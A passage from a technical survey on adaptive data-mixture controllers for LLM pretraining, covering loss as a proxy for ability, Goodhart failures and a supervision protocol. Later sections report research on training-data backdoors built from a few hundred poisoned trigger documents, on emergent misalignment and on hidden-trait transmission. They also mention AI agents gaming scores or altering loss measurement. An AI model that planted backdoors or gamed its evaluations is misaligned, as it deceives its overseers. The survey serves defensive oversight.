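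*Olmix* trains small models on many mixtures and fits a separate formula for each of 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. The formula has the same exponential form as the data mixing laws, but it predicts the loss on correct answers instead of the loss on training sources. The method then looks for the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on repetition:

$$p_j \le \frac{k\,N_j}{R},$$

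where $N_j$ is the number of tokens available from source $j$, $R$ is the length of the run in tokens and $k$ is the maximum number of passes. With a limit of four passes, a source of 20 billion tokens can supply at most 8% of a run of 1,000 billion. Developers can check this before training starts, whereas a controller without such a limit may exhaust a small source during the run.

The mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best model. Models with 1 billion parameters did better when the method also penalised large departures from the natural mixture. Because the predictions contain errors, searching for the best predicted score tends to select mixtures that are worse than predicted. A controller that follows an imperfect loss signal has the same problem.

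Trial models have to be large enough to rank mixtures correctly. Rankings from models with 1 million parameters correlated only moderately (0.73) with rankings from models with 1 billion, but the correlation was about 0.89 for trial models with 15 million parameters or more. *RegMix-D*, however, found almost no difference between trial models with 1 million and 120 million parameters. One possible reason is that, according to *Olmix*, the public RegMix code builds "1-million-parameter" models that have closer to 15 million parameters.

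The number of trial runs grows in proportion to the number of sources. *Olmix* recommends at least 3*m* + 3 runs for *m* sources, which makes 75 runs for 24 topics. If each run trains a model with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, the 75 runs together take about 7% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. This share is smaller when the final model is larger.

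In a test with 64 sources, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture from *Olmix* matched the final performance of the natural mixture in about a third of the training steps. This gain isn't comparable to Aioli's 0.8% because the two tests have different goals and baselines. *Olmix* tests its models on the kinds of tasks it chose the mixture for and compares them with the natural mixture, while Aioli is designed to predict all its training sources well and is compared with the uniform mixture.

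## Checking that lower loss brings the abilities wanted

Most of the comparisons in the previous section judged a mixture by its loss, but developers want a model that can answer questions, write programs and solve problems. There is good evidence that loss and task scores move together. However, that evidence comes from experiments that kept the training data fixed, whereas a controller changes the data during training.

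### Loss as a predictor of task scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that loss tracks ability, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. For each task, all three models followed the same curve of score against training loss, so a small model after long training and a large model after short training scored about the same if their losses were equal. On trivia questions and on HellaSwag, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, largely followed the same curves.

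Four of the tasks had a threshold: MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. All three large models stayed at chance on these tasks until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, then improved steadily. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance throughout. A controller that lowered the loss from 2.6 to 2.3 would have made progress towards the threshold, but scores on all four tasks would have stayed at chance.

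### From the loss on one dataset to the loss on another

Losses on different datasets are also related in a regular way, as Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from web text to pure program code, and fitted curves of the form

$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss on one dataset, $E_0$ its estimated floor, $L_1$ the loss on another dataset and $E_1$ the lowest value that $L_1$ can reach. The constants $K$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit.

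The team used this formula to compare pairs of models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different training datasets, with each model's loss measured on its own data. The exponent $\kappa$ lay between 0.88 and 1.13, so the reducible losses were nearly proportional. The factor $K$ varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. The curves remained accurate for models with 20 times the compute of any model in the fit.

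A curve of the same form describes a single model that trains on one dataset and is tested on another. Here $E_1$ is instead the lowest loss on the second dataset that training on the first can produce, and it can be well above the loss from training on the second dataset itself.

The exponent relating loss on web text to loss on code was above one, so each further reduction in web-text loss lowered the loss on code by less. With invented values of 2 for $\kappa$ and 1 for $K$, lowering the reducible loss on web text from 1.0 to 0.5 nats lowers the loss on code by 0.75 nats, while removing the remaining 0.5 lowers it by only 0.25. On multiple-choice tasks the reverse was often true, and the last improvements in training loss helped most. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that such tasks resemble rare text, which models learn late or only when they are large.

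### What a controller changes

Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed. They also checked the published results of the LLaMA models, which were trained on a different corpus, but again compared models within one family. In the experiments of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, each curve from training loss to test loss belongs to one training dataset. Raising the share of code from 10% to 30% creates a new dataset with its own $K$, $\kappa$ and $E_1$. The team could estimate the scaling law of a new dataset from as few as eight models trained on it, but training eight models for every change of weights is impractical for a controller.

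A changing mixture also distorts the average training loss directly. In the invented example, web text, code and log files have losses of 2.80, 1.20 and 5.00 nats, so sampling them equally gives an average of 3.00. If the controller changes the shares to 45%, 50% and 5%, the average drops to 2.11, below the threshold of 2.2, even though the model hasn't changed.

Measuring loss on held-out text in fixed proportions removes this distortion, but models with different abilities can still have the same average loss. Suppose the held-out set is half web text and half code. One model has losses of 2.70 on web text and 1.20 on code, and another has 2.80 and 1.10. Both average 1.95, but the second is probably better at programming. A similar difference may explain why the model trained with ADO did slightly better on tasks than the one trained on the natural mixture, although its loss on the Pile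 was slightly higher.

Du and colleagues noticed that a single loss, averaged over a 4:1 mix of English and Chinese text, predicted scores in both languages. They infer that models learn the two at similar rates. That may be true, but the fixed ratio also helps the average predict both scores. If a controller cut Chinese to 2% of the data, the average could keep falling while the Chinese scores got worse.

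### Tokens that decide an answer

Even on text that closely matches the task, the average loss weights every token equally. For example, a worked solution to a school mathematics problem might have 95 tokens of ordinary wording and five that decide the answer, such as the choice between adding and multiplying or the digits of a result. The numbers below are invented.

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
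|---|---|---|
| Loss on each ordinary token | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Loss on each deciding token | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average loss over all 100 tokens | 0.970 | 0.895 |
| Probability of all five deciding tokens | 13.5% | 1.8% |

The average falls by 0.075 nats, many times Aioli's gain over uniform sampling, but the model becomes far less likely to produce the right answer. A controller could cause this by moving training from mathematics to web text, which would improve the model's wording but worsen its arithmetic. The last row assumes that the model must follow this exact solution. Real models can reach the answer in other ways, so their scores would fall less.

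A large gain in ability can also barely change the average loss. If the loss fell only on the deciding tokens, from 0.40 to 0.20, the average would fall by just 0.01, while the probability of the right answer would rise to 37%. Recording losses by source doesn't solve this problem, because a mathematics source also consists mostly of wording.

### Scores that jump

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is either 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.40. If the correct option rises to 0.30, the loss on it falls by 1.10 nats, but the score stays at 0. If it then rises to 0.38 while the wrong option falls to 0.35, the loss falls by another 0.24 nats and the score becomes 1. Some researchers argue that abilities seem to appear suddenly in language models because of this kind of scoring.

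Du and colleagues tested this objection on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures: the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all options. Both measures still showed a threshold at about the same loss.

The Brier score also improved slightly above the threshold, but it can improve even if the model gets no better at identifying correct answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5, while a model that spreads its probability evenly gets a better score of 0.75. Both models give the correct option 25% on average. So scoring can produce a jump, but it probably doesn't explain every threshold. The flat losses before a sudden gain, described earlier, can't come from how tasks are scored.

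### Different models at the same loss

In 2022, Hong Liu and others showed that language models with nearly identical pretraining loss can differ substantially on downstream tasks. They proposed the curvature of the loss around the final parameters as a better guide to downstream performance. In more recent experiments, teams have changed the optimiser, its settings or the shape of the network, all of which can alter the downstream scores a model gets at a given loss.

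The largest difference at equal loss comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*. An ordinary optimiser computes the gradients of several batches at the same parameters, then takes a step. Nexus moves a copy of the model a little after each batch, computes the next gradient at the new position, and passes the total displacement to the ordinary optimiser in place of the gradient. They show that, to a good approximation, this favours parameters where the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. The method needs hardly any extra computation.

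The models in the table had 3 billion parameters, and the two models in each pair trained on the same data. AdamW is the standard optimiser. In the first two pairs, the learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell at the end, whereas a cosine schedule lowers it gradually.

| Training | Optimiser | Pretraining loss | GSM8K | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 1.606 | 44 | 37.1 |
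| Standard | Nexus | 1.602 | 59 | 40.3 |
| Twice the tokens | AdamW | 1.591 | 54 | 38.0 |
| Twice the tokens | Nexus | 1.588 | 62 | 41.7 |
| Cosine schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 60 | 41.0 |
| Cosine schedule | Nexus | 1.528 | 59 | 43.4 |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappeared under the cosine schedule, where AdamW reached 60 by itself. The gain in the average score was steadier, at 2.4 to 3.7 points, but the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 32.8 to 29.6 in the standard run. Among the three AdamW models, those with lower loss scored better, which supports using loss as a signal.

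All the GSM8K scores are whole numbers, which may mean the team tested only 100 problems. If so, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The main result is somewhat more certain than this suggests, because the Nexus model still solved more than 95% of the problems the AdamW model solved. But each result may depend on the particular training run, and Chen and colleagues used in-house data that others can't easily check.

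They explain the effect with a simplified model in which the loss on each source is a bowl in parameter space, with its own lowest point. Training on $K$ sources finds the parameters with the lowest average. If the bowls all have steepness $a$ and their lowest points have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss on a new source of the same kind is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K}.$$

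With two sources and a steepness of 1, a variance of 1 adds 0.50 nats and a variance of 0.04 adds 0.02, even though the training loss is the same. The model with the higher variance is a compromise between distant solutions, while the other is close to a good solution for each source.

The measurements fit this explanation only loosely. Nexus shortened the distance between the trained model and the best parameters for GSM8K by less than 3%. The gradients of the training data and of GSM8K were slightly less aligned than with AdamW, even though GSM8K showed the largest gain of any test. The evidence for the improvement itself is stronger, since the loss on the correct answers fell on all eight tests in the standard run.

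Chen and colleagues also varied the share of mathematics in the training data, using 10%, 40% or 70%. As that share grew, the advantage of Nexus shrank on mathematics and rose from 1.1 to 5.8 points on general knowledge. Nexus therefore seems to help whichever source has the smaller share, as a developer might want a controller to do. But the team published only an average pretraining loss for each model, so losses on individual sources may have differed between models by more than the average did. Nexus has also so far failed to work with Muon, the optimiser used in LARE's main experiments.

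The shape of the network can also affect how well training loss predicts abilities. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 128 wide layers and the other with 512 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but its average score on 14 tests was 52.2, against 52.3 for the deep model.

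The comparison shows that a visibly lower loss brought no improvement on average, but not that the wide model did worse. The wide model won eight of the 14 tests, mostly on common sense and language, while the deep model was ahead on GSM8K (38.1 against 35.3), MMLU and the Chinese examinations. The gap on GSM8K is only about one and a half standard errors, and the two models also had different learning rates.

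### Lower loss before fine-tuning, worse results after it

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, so they also care how well it learns from fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studied this by varying weight decay, a setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step and has a common default of 0.1.

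The longest runs trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The default weight decay gave the lowest held-out loss, 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 for a weight decay of 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0. After fine-tuning on six sets of step-by-step reasoning problems, the model with 0.3 did best on average, and the one with 1.0 also beat the default, although its perplexity before fine-tuning had been 10% higher.

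Before fine-tuning, the models with lower loss also scored higher on five tests of language and common sense, at 61%, 60% and 56%. The higher weight decay made the models better at learning something new. Han and colleagues found that it also made them memorise less of their training text and sort their internal representations more cleanly, but they say these are correlations and don't establish the cause.

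The exception is fairly small. These long runs covered only four values of weight decay, and across all the experiments, lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. In shorter runs, loss was lowest with more weight decay than the default, though usually less than gave the best results after fine-tuning.

The link between lower loss and better abilities broke down more completely outside ordinary text. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in missing symbols in written molecular formulas. In one experiment, they saved a small model 17 times during four passes over the data and tested each version on 36 tasks, such as predicting a chemical property. The loss fell throughout, but on 26 of the tasks, lower loss was associated with worse predictions by a simple classifier trained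 on the model's frozen representations. When they fine-tuned the whole model instead, the results levelled off early.

Performance peaked before the end of the first pass, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The curvature measure proposed by Liu's team also failed to predict the decline. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports a similar decline within single runs for models of electrical brain recordings. Language models may be less exposed to this failure, because predicting text is closer to answering questions than filling in symbols is to predicting a property. The failure is most likely where the training text has little to do with the task.

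These experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in ability. None of them held the loss constant while varying the mixture, so they don't measure how large the difference becomes when a controller changes the data.

### Loss on correct answers

Developers can measure loss only on the correct answers to test questions, which brings it closer to the task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this measure changed smoothly with training loss, without the jumps seen in accuracy. *Olmix* uses a similar measure to choose its data mixture. Measuring loss this way takes one pass through the model per question and needs no generated text, but someone has to supply questions with known answers.

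The measure does not account for changes in the probability of wrong answers. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while that of a wrong one rises from 0.15 to 0.40. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.41 nats, but the model's choice changes from right to wrong. A mild real case appears in the Nexus experiments of Chen and colleagues. Under the cosine schedule, Nexus lowered the loss on GSM8K answers by 0.043 nats, more than in the standard run, but the score dropped by a point.

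A controller could also lower this loss by teaching the model the format of the test. If the questions are multiple choice, it might favour a source full of quizzes. The worst case is a source that contains the test questions themselves, because a controller that follows the loss on answers would increase that source's share. Chen and colleagues found training samples from their benchmarks in public datasets, and report that these inflated some scores.

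### Measures from expert solutions

For tasks that require long reasoning, the final answer is only a small part of what the model has to get right. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, therefore run the model over complete solutions written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. At every token they compute ten quantities, including the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, and the entropy of those predictions. They average each quantity under eight weightings, for example by the token's rarity or the model's uncertainty, which gives 80 measures from a single pass.

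Weighting tokens can correct the average in the earlier example. If each of the five deciding tokens counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the average loss rises from 0.79 to 0.87, so it reflects the deterioration. But rarity is an imperfect guide to importance, because a common word such as "not" or a single digit can decide an answer.

The team ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. A combination of the measures, fitted on four tests and applied to the other two, had a mean rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Another method, which weights the loss by an expert model's probabilities, did no better, at 0.33, so emphasising certain tokens isn't enough by itself.

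This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, whose models shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. The 18 models differed in all of these and in their later training, which makes them much harder to compare by loss. In the closest test to a controller's problem, Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training corpora for a model with 1 billion. They report that the rankings were as good as those from direct task tests and took about 10,000 times less compute.

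No single measure was best on every task. Even when chosen using the scores from all six tests, the best single measure reached a correlation of only 0.62, while the best combination of three reached 0.88. When the team chose three measures using some tests and applied them to others, the correlation fell to 0.78. With 82,160 possible combinations of three and only 18 models, some of the fit must be due to chance, as it would be if a developer tuned a combination on a few trial mixtures.

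A controller that uses such a measure to steer training could also improve the measure without improving the abilities wanted. The expert solutions came from three language models, so the controller could do this by choosing text that resembles their style. Some of the 80 measures use the model's own entropy without checking whether its guesses are right, and training on repetitive text might lower that entropy.

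### Periodic task tests

The most direct check is to give the model tasks during the run and score its answers. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 test problems. If the answers average 300 tokens, one round of testing generates about 400,000 tokens, fewer than Albalak and colleagues used in a single training batch. The computation is therefore modest, but the model generates tokens one at a time, so a round takes much longer than a pass over existing text. Programming tasks also require running the generated code, and some tasks need human judges.

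The scores are noisy, and below a threshold they contain no signal. At 40% accuracy, a GSM8K score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. If a controller tried ten equally good mixtures and kept the one with the best score, that mixture would look about 2 points better than it is. The developer therefore needs fresh problems for the final judgement, as with held-out losses. Preferably these would come from a different kind of task, because more problems of the same kind would not show whether the model had merely specialised in them.

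## Supervising the controller and looking for what the loss leaves out

A controller acts on the losses it receives and cannot detect when they stop tracking learning. It also cannot react to changes in the model that barely affect any source's average loss. People, or tests that the controller cannot influence, have to check for both.

### Four ways a loss can stop tracking learning

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures of the kind Goodhart's law describes into four types, by what breaks the link between a proxy measure and the goal.

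In the *regressional* kind, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest readings also tends to pick large errors. If 22 sources are equally useful and the readings of their progress have a standard error of 0.05 nats, the highest reading will on average be about 0.10 nats above the truth, and a controller that follows it will shift training for no reason. If the sources' true differences are instead about as large as the errors, then on average half of a source's apparent lead is error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the second case, the controller would halve every apparent lead before acting on it.

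That correction assumes that extreme errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds that normally distributed errors do little harm. If extreme errors are common enough, though, a higher reading among the top ones can go with a worse result. Errors in a loss averaged over thousands of documents are usually close to normally distributed, but errors in the loss for a small source with a few corrupted files may not be.

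The *extremal* kind occurs when the controller takes the run outside the range where the measure was checked. Suppose a code share of *s* changes the loss on web text by −0.20*s* + 0.25*s*² nats, and the trial runs covered only shares of 10% and 20%. A straight line through those two points predicts that 80% code would lower the loss by 0.105 nats. The true change at 80% is zero, and the best share is 40%. The relation can also change abruptly, for example when a source runs out of fresh text and the model begins to memorise the repeated text.

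In the *causal* kind, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Du and colleagues varied model size and length of training, and increasing either one lowers the loss and raises task scores. A developer might notice in such data that models with a low loss on encyclopedia articles answer more questions correctly, and set a controller to lower that loss by sampling more encyclopedia text. But the earlier models did better because they were larger or had trained for longer, and the controller changes neither. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training on human preferences. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that grades answers may learn to reward length, and selecting by its grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

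The *adversarial* kind requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A data supplier paid by how much of its text a run uses has a similar incentive to provide text that scores well under the controller's rule, whether or not the model needs it. The controller itself can also be the other party if it is an AI agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this kind in its own 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, but that reason may not hold for newer models.

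### What a source average hides

Suppose a source of 10 billion tokens contains 250 unusual documents of 1,000 tokens each. A change of 3 nats in the loss on them is large, enough to take a token from a probability of 5% to near certainty. It moves the source's average by

$$3 \times \frac{250{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000075 \text{ nats.}$$

Averaging for longer doesn't help. If the spread between sequences is 0.5 nats, as assumed earlier, even an average over all 10 billion tokens would have a standard error of about 0.00016 nats, twice the size of the change. A held-out set would usually miss the documents, because a random sample of 2 million tokens, the amount Xia and colleagues used for each source, has about a 5% chance of containing any of them.

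Recording the highest document losses as well as the average helps only a little. If the source has 10 million documents, the top 0.1% are 10,000 documents, and the 250 make up at most 2.5% of those. A team is more likely to find them if it groups documents by a shared feature, such as a repeated phrase or a common origin, and records each group's loss.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Documents this rare can still change a model. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, and an attacker can plant one by publishing text that ends up in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter,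 and the rest on half or double that. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. Without the trigger, the output stayed coherent. Success depended on how many poisoned documents a model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

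A controller can therefore affect the outcome through its sampling weights. Suppose a source contains 250 such documents and a fixed mixture would use 40% of the source, so the model trains on about 100 of them. If a controller makes the source's share two and a half times as large, the model trains on all 250.

The loss on the poisoned documents would also be misleading. Their random tokens come from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If the model uses the same vocabulary, its loss on each random token is about 12.2 nats even after it has learned the backdoor perfectly, so a high loss here does not show that learning has failed.

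Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether a different poison, planted in public discussions to favour one answer over another, survives instruction tuning. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the planted answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. About 40% of this effect remained after instruction tuning at that size, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

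Heavier contamination does show in the loss. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and compared each model with a clean twin on clean held-out text. The fractional increase in perplexity was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training time. This is surprising because, near the minimum of a smooth loss, a small shift in the parameters raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift, which would make $a$ equal to 2. Halder and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from rare examples with a large influence on the model.

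Suppose $C$ is 1. Poisoning 1% of the text would then raise perplexity by 1% if the exponent were 1, and by 0.01% if it were 2. At a poisoned share of 0.00016%, the increase would be too small to measure with either exponent. A clean held-out set can therefore reveal bulk contamination, but it does not protect against a backdoor.

### A narrow source with broad effects

A source can also do harm while its loss falls as intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and named *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model learned what the source taught, and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But on selected questions unrelated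 to programming, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as violent advice or praise for the enslavement of humans, while the original model never did.

In a control experiment, the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, and training on the same code did not have this broad effect. Two sources can therefore contain the same answers, and probably have similar losses on them, yet change a model's behaviour in very different ways.

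Betley and colleagues also tested an open model every 10 steps during fine-tuning. Before step 40, its coding behaviour began to differ from that of a model trained on secure code. Its alignment began to differ after about step 40, and both differences kept growing. They conclude that stopping early is not a simple remedy.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most of their combinations of models and datasets, the model's answers to general questions became more misaligned as its loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model with the same low loss and clearly better-aligned answers. A controller that rewards falling loss would give a data source like this more weight while the misalignment grew.

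These experiments used fine-tuning sources that contained only the narrow examples, so they don't show how much of this text a pretraining mixture could contain before the effect appears. Zhang and colleagues also trained only with *LoRA*, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Reading the documents is not a complete safeguard either. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the team considers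 the simplicity of the traits a limitation and says the mechanism is unclear.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters but found it fragile. In one series, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the team tested the same model without the opening instruction it had seen in training. The effect also depended on how many parameters LoRA added, and it vanished when the team trained all the model's parameters. Ordinary pretraining trains all of them, so this channel is probably a concern mainly for fine-tuning.

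The loss on the sequences measures how well the student predicts numbers, so it can fall normally whether or not the student takes on the trait.

### When a new mixture brings out a behaviour

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a hidden trait stronger. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for users called Michael. A student trained on these alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 sequences written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, and never if it didn't. With the total fixed at 30,000 sequences, the German rate was zero when all or none of them were written under the German instruction, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

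Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so it is impossible to tell from those examples which one goes with German. Suppose the trait is predicted as $3w_1 + w_2$, where $w_1$ is the weight on the task, a strong feature, and $w_2$ is the weight on the name, a weak one. The strengths 3 and 1 are invented. In the poisoned examples the sum should be 1, and training tends toward small weights, which gives $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The task then accounts for 90% of the trait and the name for 10%, so the name alone has little effect on an unrelated question. Clean examples have the task without the name or the trait, so they require $3w_1 = 0$. The name must then account for the whole trait, which makes $w_2 = 1$.

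The same pattern appeared without a teacher model. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on graded tasks when instructed to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. The language models in these experiments were all trained with LoRA, but a small image classifier behaved the same way when all its parameters were trained.

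This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. But their fine-tuning sets always contained equal numbers of harmful questions with and without the trigger, and the ones without it were followed by refusals. The sets therefore already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

A controller changes such contrasts whenever it changes the mixture. Finding nothing wrong with a source on its own, or in a behavioural test at one set of mixture weights, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well at another.

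### Learned policies as controllers

The controllers described so far follow rules that a developer can read. AC-ODM, the controller of Ma and colleagues, learns its rule by reinforcement learning. One network, the *actor*, takes in each source's loss and its latest change, the number of samples drawn from each source, the training step, and the size of some of the model's parameters and their updates. It returns sampling weights. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the reward those weights will bring. AC-ODM rewards agreement between the sources' gradients, so the loss is an input to the controller but not what it directly maximises.

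In tests of a 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, AC-ODM matched the final perplexity of Online Data Mixing after 28,356 steps instead of 41,667, and each step took only 0.4% longer. In a second mode, the actor learned on a 410-million-parameter trial model and then guided the large model's training without learning further. The large model needed 12,010 steps in this mode, but including the trial run, the whole process was only 1.47 times faster than Online Data Mixing.

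The task scores are harder to believe. The best model reportedly solved 72.6% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt, after training on 50 billion tokens with a reduced share of GitHub code. LARE's model, which had more parameters and trained on almost five times as many tokens, solved 24.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute the high score to better optimisation and transferable reasoning, but an error in the evaluation would be a simpler explanation. On MMLU, most of the models scored close to chance.

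A learned policy needs closer supervision than a formula, because a developer can't tell from its 17 million parameters how it will respond to losses it wasn't trained on. A policy transferred from a smaller model is especially prone to this extremal kind of failure, since the larger model soon reaches losses that the trial run never produced.

### AI agents that change the training run

An AI agent can change much more than weights. In *autoresearch*, a coding agent edits a training script, runs a short experiment and keeps the edit if a score improves. It often repeats this hundreds of times without supervision. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports such a run with nine agents, scored by loss on a fixed set of held-out web text. The agents ran 75 experiments in about 6.4 hours and kept eight, one of which only recorded the baseline. The loss fell from 0.998 to 0.978 bits per byte.

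The total gain of 0.020 is almost certainly real, because it is about 20 times the noise between random seeds (0.001). The individual steps are less certain, because the seven improvements averaged 0.003 and the best of 75 useless edits would look about 0.0024 better than the baseline by luck alone. All the edits were scored on the same text, so measuring how much of the gain carries over to other text would require a second held-out set.

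*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reduced validation bits per byte by 0.81% on one of its three tasks. An external evaluator, which the agents could not alter, scored each submission and checked that it followed the rules. An audit also covered 157 submissions. Keeping the evaluator separate matters because an agent with access to the training code can lower validation loss by changing how the loss is measured instead of improving the model.

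Agents differ in how they treat an imperfect score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same instructions, budget and starting code for a program that matches Quran recitations to verses. The paper compares when the agents stopped, what kind of program they built and how willing they were to exploit weaknesses in the score. The loop was the same as in language-model training, although the task was different.

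Twelve hours into a run logged in *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on the later stages of training, an agent compared validation answers from before training with those from after 25 steps and found that answers were still being cut off. In a single turn, it rewrote how the training job generates answers, removed the larger logic puzzles, split the mathematics problems by source, ordered a new training dataset and stopped the running job. With so many changes made at once, an improvement in the next score wouldn't show which of them helped.

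### A protocol for the run

The following protocol is for a pretraining run of 60,000 steps in which the controller updates every 400 steps. The thresholds are illustrative, and a team should set its own based on the variation between repeated trial runs.

At every update, the team should log each source's training and held-out loss, its tokens and passes so far, the raw signal, and the sampling weights before and after. The team should also record which documents went into each batch, so that if someone later discovers a bad document, they can find out when the model saw it and which checkpoint was saved before then.

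The controller should change each source's share of the training data by at most a tenth of its current value per update. Doubling a share then takes at least eight updates, or 3,200 steps, which gives a person time to check the change. Every share should stay within the range that the trial runs covered, and the controller should stop sampling a source after four passes through it unless tests on that source support more.

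The controller should read only the first of three held-out sets. A separate process should use the second to decide whether to intervene. Each intervention leaks a little information about the second set into training, so the third should stay untouched until the final evaluation. Three times during the run, a copy of the model should also be trained for 1,000 steps on the fixed fallback mixture and compared with the main model. These comparisons add about 5% to the compute.

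People supervising the controller should test the model's behaviour as well as its task performance. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 answers. Some of the prompts should use the format of each source, since Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers in the form of code. Supervisors should repeat the tests whenever a source's share has moved by a quarter since the last round. However many ordinary prompts they use, the tests won't reliably find a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

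The team should switch to the fixed mixture if the second held-out loss on any source rises by more than 0.02 nats over three readings, if the copy on the fixed mixture does better, or if part of the log is missing. They should choose that mixture before the run and adjust it for the text already used. If the model fails a behavioural test, the team should instead return to a version saved before the problem, because the model keeps what it has learned when the mixture changes, and extra clean data might even strengthen it.

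| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
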